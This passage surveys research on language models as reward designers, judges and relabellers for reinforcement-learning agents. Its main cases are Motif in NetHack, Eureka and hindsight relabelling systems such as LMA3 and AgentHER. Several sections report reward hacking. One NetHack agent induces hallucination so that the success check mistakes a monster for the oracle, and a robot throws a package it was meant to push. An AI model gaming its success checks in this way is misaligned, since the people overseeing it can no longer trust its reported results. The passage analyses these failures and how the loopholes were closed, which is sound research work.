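In one recorded comparison, message a is "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." Message b, which appears when the player bumps into a wall, is "It's solid stone." Llama 2 chose a, with the explanation that the staircase offered a way deeper into the dungeon and the helmet could help in combat. The choice is sensible, although a staircase up leads away from the deeper levels.

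Suppose the reward model gives a value of 0.5 to a and 0.2 to b. Then P(a ≻ b) is 0.57 and the loss is 0.55. Training pushes the two values apart, and once they differ by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If Llama 2 had answered None, the loss would have been lowest if the two values were equal.

In the third phase, the agent plays the game and receives the reward model's output as an intrinsic reward, after two adjustments. With the outputs rescaled to an average of zero, the reward for a message is

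r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The threshold ε is the median of the reward model's outputs, so the lower half of them earn nothing. If the staircase message has a rescaled value of 1.2, it pays 1.2 the first time, 0.15 the second time and 0.04 the third. However often the agent returns to the staircase, it can never collect more than about 1.2 times the first payment, because the series 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … converges to roughly 1.2. The agent trains on a weighted sum of this reward and the game's own, or on this reward alone.

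Dividing by repeat counts was essential. Without it, the reward encouraged the agent to seek out armour and weapons that it had no action for using, and the agent got stuck in endless loops. The threshold removes noise from unreliable judgements, but it also removes some information. For example, messages about kicking the player's kitten had some of the lowest values, but after thresholding the agent earns zero for them instead of a penalty.

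### What Motif's agents learned

An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself. Combining the two rewards raised the score further. Klissarov and colleagues also set tasks with a single reward for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents with Motif's reward made significant progress on these tasks, while agents with the task reward alone, or with random network distillation added, never succeeded. On an easier task that required reaching only the second level, Motif learned faster, but random network distillation reached a higher final success rate.

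The language model's preferences account for much of the benefit. In a control that gave every message the same value, the agent made no meaningful progress on the hardest task tested. The messages with the highest values included "The door opens.", "You find a hidden door." and "You descend the stairs." These events tend to come before something valuable, though they have no value in themselves. An agent receives a novelty bonus only after it reaches a new place, while Motif rewards it for opening the door that leads there. This makes credit assignment easier because the reward arrives closer to the action that earned it. The reward model also tended to assign higher values to longer messages, which was less useful.

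The score-trained agent rushed down the stairs, where it collected gold and died early. Motif's agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, which eventually earned it more points, though it was not necessarily better at pursuing them. Killing its own pet also earns an agent points, and the score-trained agent did so 99.4% of the time. The agent with Motif's reward killed its pet 33.4% of the time, though this figure varied widely between runs.

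Larger versions of Llama 2 produced better rewards. The agent reached the third level more often as the model grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, repeated the comparison on two tasks with the newer Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions, which suggests that a modest model is enough to judge short messages from the early part of NetHack.

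The prompt can also steer the agent. Klissarov and colleagues replaced the prompt's hints about good play with one of three instructions and trained a separate agent for each. The table compares these agents with one whose prompt had neither hints nor instructions.

| Instruction | Effect on the agent | Messages that rose most in value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise gold | 106% more gold | "In what direction?", "$ - 2 gold pieces." |
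| Go down the dungeon | 17% more descents | "The door resists!", "You can see again." |
| Engage in combat | 150% more kills | "You hit the newt.", "You see here a jackal corpse." |

Some of these changes had side effects. For example, the instruction to fight also raised the value of the message that appears when the player is about to attack the pet, because the instruction did not specify whom to fight.

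### Finding the oracle by hallucinating

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives in one branch of the dungeon, below the fifth level. The agent gets a reward of 50, and only on reaching the oracle. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. The agent with both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded in about 30% of episodes. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched it play, they saw that it almost never left the first level.

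The agent had found another way to satisfy the program that checks for success. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and immediately ate the corpse. A hallucinating player in NetHack sees monsters as other characters, which change from moment to moment. The agent then found another monster and stayed near it without fighting back, even when it attacked. If the agent survived and was still hallucinating, the monster might eventually appear as the oracle. The program checked only whether a nearby character looked like the oracle, so it marked the task complete.

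This is a case of reward hacking, and Klissarov and colleagues call the underlying problem misalignment by composition. They define it as misaligned behaviour that emerges from optimising a combination of rewards, each of which leads to aligned behaviour when optimised alone. An agent trained on only the task reward did not find the trick, because it never learned to do anything useful. With Motif's reward, the agent learned to survive and kill monsters, and it used these skills to exploit the task reward.

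The term implies that neither reward was at fault, which is debatable. The loophole was in the task's success check from the start, and the agent trained on the task reward alone failed to exploit it only because it was too weak to find it. On this reading, the language model judged the messages reasonably well, and the agent's new abilities exposed a fault that people had written into the task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the episode in a collection of 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems. It argues that large pretrained models have not removed failures of this general kind and can make them worse.

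Klissarov and colleagues then closed the loophole by counting a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. With both rewards, the agent still learned to find the real oracle, though less often than it had achieved the false success. With Motif's reward alone, it did only slightly better than the other methods. The original 30% therefore measures how often the agent satisfied the check, and is weak evidence of how often it could reach the oracle.

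A small change to the prompt also stopped the agent from using the trick, even though the loophole was still open. The new prompt called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the model to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to "show improvement" towards the goal. A person would take the two prompts to mean almost the same thing, but with the new wording the agent went down through the dungeon and looked for the oracle as intended. The wording changed some of Llama 2's preferences, which changed the values in the reward model and eventually the agent's strategy. Two prompts are too few to establish which change was responsible, and nobody could have predicted the result by reading them.

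The same rewording did not significantly change the game score. Many styles of play can earn points, so small changes in the reward matter less than in a task with one narrow definition of success.

### Labelling events while the agent trains

The 500,000 pairs in Motif's first phase came from agents trained on the game's score, and Klissarov and colleagues used these pairs even for the tasks with sparse rewards. This is awkward for a new environment, which may have no such score to train on. If the designer already had a reward that produced varied and competent play, there would be less need for a language model. Collecting the data also added a billion steps of play, and labelling it can take several days of computing time on graphics processors.

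Zheng and colleagues built ONI, a system that doesn't need a separate dataset. While the agent plays, a language model on another machine labels messages from the agent's own experience, and the system uses these labels to update the reward during training. New messages enter a queue, and the language model labels the most recent ones first. The agent doesn't wait for the labels and keeps playing with whatever reward is available.

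As a result, the language model labels only a tiny share of the observations. The basic training program runs 480 copies of NetHack and collects about 32,000 steps per second. With ONI's additions, it still collects 26,000 to 30,000. In a run of two billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters labelled about 810,000 messages, or around 0.04% of the observations. On an older graphics processor, the share was 0.02% or less.

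Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning these labels into a reward.

- Retrieval: the language model labels each message as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and the program stores the label in a table. When the same message appears again, the agent receives the stored value. A message without a label earns 0.
- Classification: a small network learns from the stored labels to predict the probability that a message is helpful. The agent earns 1 if this probability exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise, so messages that the language model has never seen can also earn a reward.
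- Ranking: the language model compares pairs of messages, and a reward model learns from its preferences as in Motif. Unlike the other two methods, ranking can give finding a rare treasure a larger reward than finding two gold pieces.

All three divide the reward by the cube of the repeat count, as Motif does.

Classification matched Motif on the game score and on the tasks of reaching the third and fourth levels. It did worse on the oracle task, which the researchers kept for completeness despite the known exploit. When agents trained without any reward from the game, classification beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. Retrieval came close to classification throughout, probably because messages such as "You find a hidden passage" recur constantly in the early game. Ranking did no better than classification, although it can express finer distinctions. Zheng and colleagues suspect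 that ranking would show an advantage in environments with more varied messages.

This small amount of labelling was apparently enough, since using four graphics processors instead of one greatly increased the number of labels but did not significantly change the agent's performance. When Zheng and colleagues randomly discarded 99% of the labels, retrieval performed much worse but classification did not, because its network could generalise from the remaining labels.

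The choice of messages mattered more than their number. In one version of ranking, the researchers stored each distinct message only once, which left about 70,000 messages to draw pairs from, and the agent failed to learn. A likely reason is that the blank message now appeared in hardly any comparisons, so the reward model estimated its value poorly. The agent sees the blank message for most of an episode, so an error in its value affects many more steps than an error on a rare message.

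Zheng and colleagues also tested ONI against a reward that takes much less computation than a language model's labels. They adapted ELLM's similarity reward by replacing its sentence embeddings with the sum of the embeddings of individual words. This reward came close to Motif and ONI on the standard tasks when it was divided by repeat counts, but without that division the agent never succeeded on any of the three tasks tested. A sum of word embeddings also cannot represent "but do not". They trained one agent to collect gold but not kill monsters and another to kill monsters but not collect gold. The two agents behaved almost identically with the word-based reward, but behaved as instructed with a language model's labels.

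### When the preferences carry little information

NetHack suits this approach because its messages describe distinct events, and a language model has read a great deal about the game. Comparing two failed attempts at a physical task is harder. Early in training, a robot arm learning to press a button doesn't come near it, and may go too high in one attempt and drift to the side in another. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini compared pairs of attempts at tasks like this one by a simulated arm, given as lists of coordinates. It agreed with the correct answers, taken from the simulator's hidden reward, only 58.2% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

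Tu and colleagues raised the accuracy to 64.8% by asking the language model about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and discarding pairs for which the answers conflicted. Treating conflicting answers as ties worked less well. They then had the language model write an improved version of the better attempt, and added this imagined attempt to the training data as the winner of a new comparison. Accuracy rose to 72.3% with the same comparison prompt. The clearer examples improved the reward model, which improved the agent's attempts, and better attempts were easier to tell apart. The final agents did about as well as, or better than, agents that learned from the simulator's correct answers.

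A language model also needs enough information to identify the agent's goal. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) rebuilt Motif with a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in a setting where the agent sets its own tasks and the language model is not told which task applies. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly treated reaching a particular place as the goal. The reward model predicted only 50.2% of DeepSeek-R1's held-out preferences, no better than chance, so the bonus gave the agent nothing to learn from. Motif's prompt without hints had worked because Llama 2 could infer what counts as progress from the game's name.

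### Rewards written as code

A language model can instead write a program that computes the reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a sentence describing a robot task and the relevant parts of the simulator's source code, without the reward function. It then searched for a good reward program by repeating a four-step loop.

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python.
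2. A separate policy trains on each candidate.
3. A fitness function, which people have supplied, measures how well each policy performs the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, its fitness and a record of how each component of the reward changed during training, and uses these to write the next 16.

Each five-round run involves training up to 80 policies, and the researchers made five runs per task. This is practical only in a very fast simulator.

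One of the published examples rewards a robotic hand for turning an object to a target orientation. In simplified form it is

R = 0.5 exp(−30d) + 0.3 exp(−10f) − 0.2p

where d is the difference between the object's orientation and the target, f is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and p is a penalty for spinning too fast. The program gives a partial reward for every small improvement, whereas the fitness function for many such tasks registers only success or failure. The code is also easy to inspect, and inspection turns up an oddity. When the speed ω exceeds 0.5, p equals exp(−5(ω − 0.5)), so the penalty is largest just above the limit and fades as the object spins faster. A search that selects candidates by the policy's final performance can keep a term like this as long as the policy does well.

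On 24 of 29 tasks, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the experts who had designed the tasks. If anything, the comparison favoured the experts, because the training settings had been tuned for their rewards. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the detailed record in step 4, the average result on the nine tasks from one of the two benchmarks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka's main limitation is that it needs a fitness function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic record with written comments from a person who watched a simulated humanoid run. The resulting gait was slightly slower than the one from Eureka's best automatic reward, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

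*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write a reward function without a search, using a sentence stating the goal and an expert's description of the environment as Python classes. Running the code and returning any error messages to GPT-4 reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on these rewards did about as well as those trained on expert rewards, or better. People can then watch videos of the policy and ask for changes. For example, after the instruction "lie down", a four-legged robot ended up the wrong way round, and one sentence of feedback corrected it.

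Reward code requires an environment that stores its state in named variables, such as the position of a fingertip or the angle of a door. A camera image has to be converted into coordinates before the program can use it. Zheng and colleagues add that it is unclear how such programs could use free-form text. A NetHack reward written as code would need rules for tens of thousands of messages, many of which matter only for what they suggest about the future. But a few lines of arithmetic run much faster than a neural network, and an engineer can correct them by hand.

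### Searching, debugging and watching the result

Later systems have tried to make the search more reliable. Eureka shows the language model only the best candidate from the latest round, so a good idea from an earlier round can be lost after a bad one. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far. It prompts the model in three ways, requesting unconventional new terms, small changes that make training more stable, or a combination of two good rewards. It uses the first prompt most often early in the search and the other two more often later.

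Chang and colleagues tested the system on six tasks against Eureka and another of its successors, RF-Agent, which searches a tree of possible rewards. All three used the language model Qwen3-Max. The scores in the table are scaled so that training on the sparse task reward scores 0 and training on the expert reward scores 1. The right-hand column, calculated from the published results, leaves out a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet.

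| Reward | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

R2E did best on every task, but its large average lead comes mostly from the cabinet, where the expert reward was poor (0.12, versus 1.00 for R2E). The gains on the other tasks are moderate. These tasks have also been public for years, so a recent language model may have seen published rewards for them. Ma and colleagues could argue that this was unlikely for GPT-4, because its training data ended around the time the tasks appeared.

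*When LLM Reward Design Fails* treats bad reward code as a debugging problem. It identifies two common faults in rewards that a language model writes in one attempt. Bonuses can pile up whether or not the agent finishes the task, and the code can give the environment's variables or actions the wrong meaning. On a grid-world task in which the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, success depended almost entirely on the quality of the reward. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across different generated rewards, but only 0.3 across repeated training runs with the same reward. On another grid, with a gap between lava squares, rewards written in one attempt lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

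The proposed remedy is a short trial run, followed by a diagnosis and up to three revisions. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the rewards, success on the key-and-door task rose from 2.3% without any added reward to 97.6%. On a harder task with a corridor, it rose from 31.2% with a single attempt to 86.7%, with large differences between runs. But much of this gain did not come from the diagnosis. In a later comparison, the first prompt fully described the environment and listed the common faults. Across three language models, including Claude Opus 5, and two tasks, none of the six differences between a single attempt and repeated revision remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Telling the model about common mistakes in advance may work nearly as well as fixing them afterwards.

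Numerical feedback also misses faults that anyone watching would notice. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead. The fitness function measured only the package's final position, so the throw counted as a success, much as a hallucinated oracle did in NetHack.

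Their system, RDA, has GPT-5 watch videos of the trained policy. It divides the instruction into subtasks, gives each a score between 0 and 1 with an explanation, and then revises the reward code. In one round the robot was pushing the package with its torso. GPT-5 noticed that the hands had only weak contact and multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by

min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

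so that pushing with the torso, or with one hand, earned nothing. The robot had been delivering the package successfully since early in the search, but its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the rounds. Eureka's policy scored 0.28.

Across four humanoid tasks, RDA had an average instruction-following score of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, though Eureka completed the tasks slightly more often. The scores were close on 12 simpler tabletop tasks, with 0.95 for RDA and 0.87 for Eureka. Another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned these scores from videos, so they also depend on its judgement. Watching the policy also doesn't resolve conflicts within the reward. In a basketball task, RDA's reward for catching the ball consistently discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

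## How does a language model describe what an agent has achieved?

A judge compares an attempt with a goal, and an attempt that misses the goal usually gets no reward. A sentence describing what the agent did instead can still make the attempt useful for training. Hindsight relabelling, which IMAGINE also used, replaces the missed goal with one that the agent achieved.

Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen receives the goal "roast an apple". It opens a drawer, takes a knife, picks up a potato and slices it before the episode ends. Relabelling changes the goal and the reward in the record, but not the actions.

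| | Goal | Actions | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | Roast an apple | Open drawer, take knife, take potato, slice potato | 0 |
| Relabelled record | Slice a potato | Open drawer, take knife, take potato, slice potato | 1 |

Training a goal-conditioned policy on the new record makes it more likely to take these actions when its goal is to slice a potato. The program can also store the record up to the second action as a success at taking the knife. The agent has practised finding and picking up ingredients, which roasting an apple also requires, though it has not yet learned to roast anything.

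In the original method, hindsight experience replay (2017), a goal could be a position in space. If a robot pushed a block to the wrong place, the program read the block's coordinates and entered them as the new goal. Goals in words have no such readout. Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, state the requirement formally. Let f_g(s) be 1 if state s satisfies goal g, and 0 otherwise. A relabelling function m takes a state and returns a goal, and for every state s it must satisfy

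f_m(s)(s) = 1

so that the returned goal is always true of the state. Several sentences can be true of one state, such as "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow", and no formula produces them.

If the agent slices a potato but the describer reports that it roasted one, the policy learns to slice when it is told to roast. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters that descriptions match behaviour. They trained a simulated robot arm to close a microwave, using descriptions of its failed attempts, and it succeeded 94% of the time. When they shuffled the descriptions among groups of attempts and changed nothing else, the success rate was 0%.

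### A vision-language model as the relabeller

Sumers and colleagues used Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter vision-language model, to teach the names of objects to a 57-million-parameter agent. The agent operated in a simulated house and had learned to lift things by imitating people. The researchers had removed from the training data every human demonstration that mentioned one of ten target objects, such as a plane or a racket, so the agent could lift these objects but had not learned their names. The experiment had four steps.

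1. The agent made about 10,000 attempts at the instruction "Lift an object" in a room containing all ten objects.
2. Flamingo received the last image of each attempt and the question "What is this object?"
3. The program put "Lift a" in front of the answer and stored the result as the attempt's instruction.
4. The agent trained again by imitating its own attempts, now paired with the new instructions.

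Before this training, the agent lifted the requested object in 7.1% of episodes, no better than chance. Afterwards it succeeded in 64.4%, compared with 97.9% for an agent trained on correct labels from the simulator. Only 54.7% of Flamingo's labels contained the expected name, so the agent did better than might be expected from their accuracy.

Sumers and colleagues then gave Flamingo 32 labelled example images. Its accuracy rose to 77.2%, but the agent's success rate fell to 52.9%. Without examples, Flamingo's wrong answers often named none of the ten objects. It called the racket a ping pong paddle, for instance, and since nobody later asked the agent to lift a ping pong paddle, the label did little harm. With examples, Flamingo guessed among the ten names when it was unsure, and a plane labelled "car" taught the agent something false about cars. The relevant measure is precision:

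precision = correct labels / labels that name any of the ten objects

Suppose 55 of 100 labels are correct, 10 name the wrong target object and 35 name something else. Accuracy is 55%, but precision is 55/65, or 85%. If 77 labels are correct and the other 23 all name the wrong target, accuracy and precision are both 77%. Across the ten objects and four sets of labels, precision affected the agent's success nearly ten times as much as accuracy did.

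The examples had made Flamingo's confidence a better guide to whether it was right, so discarding doubtful labels helped. When the researchers dropped the least confident half of the labels made with examples, the agent's success rate rose from 52.9% to 78.6%. Without examples, the same filter raised it only from 64.4% to 66.1%.

The question given to Flamingo determines what the agent learns. In a test with five objects in five colours, asking "What color is this object?" about the same attempts produced an agent that succeeded at lifting objects by colour 80.6% of the time. Flamingo did worse at sorting objects into food and toys, because it identified the simulated fruit as toy fruit and often answered "toy" or "both".

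### LMA3: one model in three roles

Flamingo described attempts at a single kind of task, which the researchers had chosen. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LMA3, an agent that starts with no tasks. It acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. At each of the 25 steps in an episode, the agent chooses from the 30 to 50 actions that the game allows at that point. One version of ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo, does three jobs, each with its own prompt.

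- The relabeller reads the actions and observations of a finished episode. It lists up to ten interesting goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one.
- The reward function reads the same episode and a list of goals. It answers yes or no for each goal and gives the step. The list includes the relabeller's own descriptions, so this is also a check for invented achievements.
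- The goal generator starts work after 4,000 episodes. It reads the previous episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has already achieved, and combines two to four of them into a new goal.

For example, the goal generator proposed a meal of a fried yellow potato and a roasted red apple on a dining chair. It broke this down into frying the potato, cooking the apple in the oven and putting both on the chair.

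To save money, Colas and colleagues used a dictionary instead of a neural network as the agent's policy. The dictionary stores the shortest known sequence of actions for each goal, which works because the kitchen is the same in every episode. To pursue a chain of subgoals, the agent plays the stored sequences in order and then explores with random actions. A mistaken description can do lasting damage because a short sequence that does not achieve the goal can replace a longer one that does.

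LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes. The number of distinct skills is smaller, because descriptions of the same skill in different words, such as "grab" and "pick up", count separately. Some descriptions used concepts that don't appear in the game's text, such as "waste food" and "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer". The goal generator was less varied and mostly proposed recipes.

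To test whether the agent had learned things that people would want, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 goals, such as slicing a red apple or opening the fridge, along with exact programs to check them. They did not give LMA3 this list, but most versions learned a large share of the goals. The researchers then used the programs to search the agent's stored action sequences and found successful sequences for 98% of the goals. Part of the agent's apparent failure therefore came from the relabeller, which had described something else when the agent achieved a goal on the list.

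A few human examples changed which achievements the relabeller described. Colas and colleagues replaced the 11 simple descriptions in the basic prompt, such as "roast a white onion", with 11 more elaborate ones, including "use the oven for the second time" and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it". The agent then collected a more diverse set of goals, and more of them combined several actions. The effect lasted throughout training, whereas adding the goal generator gave only a slight boost. The search found about as many of the 69 simple goals with the elaborate examples (98%) as without them (99%).

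Colas and colleagues also compared the reward function's answers with human labels on 100 episodes.

| | Model answers "achieved" | Model answers "not achieved" |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved, according to people (56 episodes) | 91% | 9% |
| Not achieved, according to people (44 episodes) | 9% | 91% |

The false positive and false negative rates were both 9%. That is about four errors among the 44 failures and five among the 56 successes, so both rates are rough estimates. With only 44 failures, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

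One run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240 at 2023 prices, and all the experiments together cost about $4,400. Colas and colleagues estimated that a neural network able to generalise to complex environments would need about a million episodes, which would cost about $22,400 per run.

### Naming too much

One remedy for a relabeller that misses some of what the agent achieved is to have it name everything. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tried this in ScienceWorld, a text game that simulates elementary-school science. The agent had to learn to freeze and boil water in a kitchen. The describer was a simple program, not a language model. It treated phrases in the game's description of the room, such as "a substance called water", as goals, and counted each as achieved when it appeared.

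| Feedback after each episode | Average score |
|---|---|
| Relevant goals only, from a list of 14 | 71.9 |
| None | 4.2 |
| Every goal achieved | 0.0 |

The agent with exhaustive feedback discovered about 50,000 goals, many of them about containers inside other containers. It learned by replaying stored attempts, but the useful ones were so rare that it almost never trained on them. Teodorescu and colleagues stopped this version halfway through the planned 800,000 steps.

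Common achievements far outnumber rare ones even when the feedback is selective. An agent acting at random for 800,000 steps opened the empty freezer 4,975 times but got water into a running sink only 68 times. Teodorescu and colleagues therefore had the agent choose a goal first and then replay an attempt that achieved it, which gives rare goals as much practice as common ones. When the agent replayed goals in proportion to the amount of stored experience, its average score fell to 50.3 and its score on the hardest goals from 50.5 to 17.2. LMA3's dictionary avoids the problem by giving each goal its own entry, but a neural network that learns thousands of goals at once would still have it.

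In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to follow instructions in Craftax-Classic, a faster copy of Crafter. A language model reads a text description of a failed attempt and suggests several instructions the agent might have been following. The program keeps a limited store of instructions and prioritizes those the agent completes some of the time. The language model sometimes suggested instructions that did not fit, especially for long attempts, so Zhang and colleagues added instructions generated by fixed rules. Over three runs, the agent outperformed the methods they compared it with on nearly every task.

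### Relabelling a robot's failures during training

Xu and colleagues work with robot policies that have already learned from human demonstrations and then improve by reinforcement learning. Their baseline, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the robot attempt the same instruction several times and compares the rewards. In simplified form, attempt i receives the training weight

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

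where Rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight attempts in a group fail, every weight is zero and the robot learns nothing.

When a group of eight attempts has a low average reward, a vision-language model receives a video of one failed attempt and a list of the objects present. It writes an instruction that describes what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the gripper touched no object. In a separate query, the model scores all eight attempts against this new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for "unsure". For example, a robot told to put a green container in a bowl might instead put a roll of tape there in two of its eight attempts. Under the instruction "put the tape in the bowl", these two attempts each receive a weight of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6, so the group now provides a training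 signal.

The robot chose its actions while following the original instruction, and training has to correct for this. The exact correction multiplies the probability ratios for every step so far, but over a long attempt the product usually shrinks to nearly zero (its median was about 2 × 10⁻¹²). Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which is slightly biased but stable.

In simulation, relabelling matched GRPO's best performance with about a fifth of the attempts. On a real robot arm, relabelling raised success at putting the green container in the bowl from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while GRPO alone reached 22%. Before training, the robot often grasped the tape whatever the instruction, and relabelling taught it what "tape" referred to. Removing the "Nothing" option, the "unsure" option or the list of objects reduced the gains. Rephrasing the original instruction, or rescoring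 the attempts without changing the instruction, helped very little.

### AgentHER: failed runs of language-model agents

Some agents are themselves language models that browse websites or call software tools. Developers commonly train them on successful runs and throw the failures away. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, rewrites the user's request so that a failed run becomes a correct response to a different request. A first step discards runs with serious errors or no useful content. GPT-4o mini then summarises what the agent achieved and writes a new request. The request is valid if it passes two tests:

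- The agent's observations support every factual claim that the request implies.
- Two language models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, each judge with enough confidence that the run is a successful response to it.

The system tries up to three times to write a valid request. The published algorithm is looser than this definition, because it can also accept a request that GPT-4o mini rated slightly below the threshold and that Qwen never checked.

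AgentHER rejected 28.5% of 3,000 failed runs on WebArena, a set of web tasks, and 24.5% of 5,000 on ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks. These figures include the runs discarded in the first step. Human annotators judged 97.1% and 96.0% of a sample of accepted pairs to be valid. They also judged 38.7% and 35.8% of the pairs rejected for low confidence to be valid, so the filter discards a good deal of usable data in exchange for precision.

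Adding the relabelled failures raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successful runs alone, across four models and both benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved from 17.8% to 26.5% on WebArena. The second judge contributed only 0.8 points of this gain, and removing the confidence filter lowered the success rate by 4.2 points. The model still reached 20.4% when the failed runs were paired with random requests, which suggests that some of the benefit came from seeing more runs. Relabelling 3,000 runs cost $2.98 with bulk discounts.

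The judges can miss errors, as one of Ding's own examples shows. A user had asked for a software project's open issues with no updates in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them down to 8 recent ones and reported that none were out of date, although the other three apparently were. The new request asked for a list of all open issues with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it because all 11 issues had appeared during the run, but the agent's final answer mentioned only 8 and so did not fulfil the new request.

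Other systems change the actions as well as the request. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (2025) has the agent identify goals it could have reached from a past attempt and write an improved sequence of actions for each. This can produce better examples than the agent's own behaviour, but the imagined actions might not work. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which the agent runs again on the rewritten task. About half of the original failures become successes.

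### What descriptions leave out

Fine movements are hard to put into words, and Colas and colleagues say LMA3 does not suit tasks such as delicate robot manipulation. Vision-language models also make mistakes about much simpler movements. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write instructions that matched recordings of mobile robots, and human judges rated only about 60% of the instructions correct. The model was good at naming landmarks and describing what the robot did, but often got the relation between the two wrong. For example, it wrote "Move along the pathway toward the building" for a robot that had left the path. The instructions were still useful for training.

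*Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on videos of one object moving left, right, up or down. Most models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, but Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 53.5%. In one model, a simple classifier could read the direction from the internal activations with more than 95% accuracy, although the model's answers were right only 27.6% of the time. The activations contained the direction, but the model failed to connect it to the right words. Training on similar videos raised its accuracy to 99.7%, with a smaller improvement on realistic scenes.

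Vision-language models also agree with experts more on broad aspects of human movement than on fine detail. *NextMotionQA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.70 for broad criteria and 0.10 for the movement of individual body parts.

If a model is shown only the end of an attempt, as Flamingo was, its description can't capture the order of events. A picture of a closed dishwasher looks the same whether the agent opened and closed it or never touched it. LMA3's relabeller reads every step in order, so it can recognise goals such as cooking an onion before cutting a pepper. It must also report the step at which the goal was achieved, because the stored sequence ends there. One worked example in its prompt says a potato was cut at the step where the player only picks it up, so a sequence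 ending there would stop before the potato was cut. For robots that follow directions, *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) describes the whole route in order and checks the description against what the robot saw, whereas earlier methods mostly relabelled the end point.

Omissions are harder to detect than false descriptions, because checking whether each label matches a video reveals the wrong labels but not the missing ones. AgentHER's human evaluation, for instance, measured whether accepted requests were valid, not how many other achievements the runs contained. *MotionAtlas* (2026), a dataset of detailed descriptions of movement in videos, found that even the most capable commercial models missed many fine details. An agent that chooses its goals from past descriptions, as LMA3 does at first, cannot deliberately practise an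 achievement that the describer never mentions. ELLM's agent lost the reward for chopping grass because of such an omission.

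## How does a language model tell an agent what to do?

A relabeller describes an attempt after it is over, whereas an instruction can still change what the agent does. In ELLM, a suggested goal determined only which events earned a reward, and the agent could ignore it. Other systems use the language model's output to choose the agent's actions or to make the policy more likely to choose some of them. The table shows how the instructions differ in content and in how often the agent receives a new one, using the example of an agent trying to mine stone in Crafter.

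| Form of instruction | Example | When the agent receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | "Make a wooden pickaxe" | When the last subgoal ends, or every so many steps |
| Action | "Move left" | At particular moments during an attempt |
| Demonstration | A recording of a whole run that ends with a piece of stone | Before training begins |

A model can suggest subgoals without information about how the agent's controls work, but the agent then needs a way to carry out those subgoals. Suggesting an action requires more information about the controls and the immediate situation.

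### A planner and a low-level policy

A language model can act as a planner that divides a task into subgoals, and a goal-conditioned policy carries out each one. For example, Gemini Pro instructs SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games. The language model makes a few decisions per task, and the policy controls every movement.

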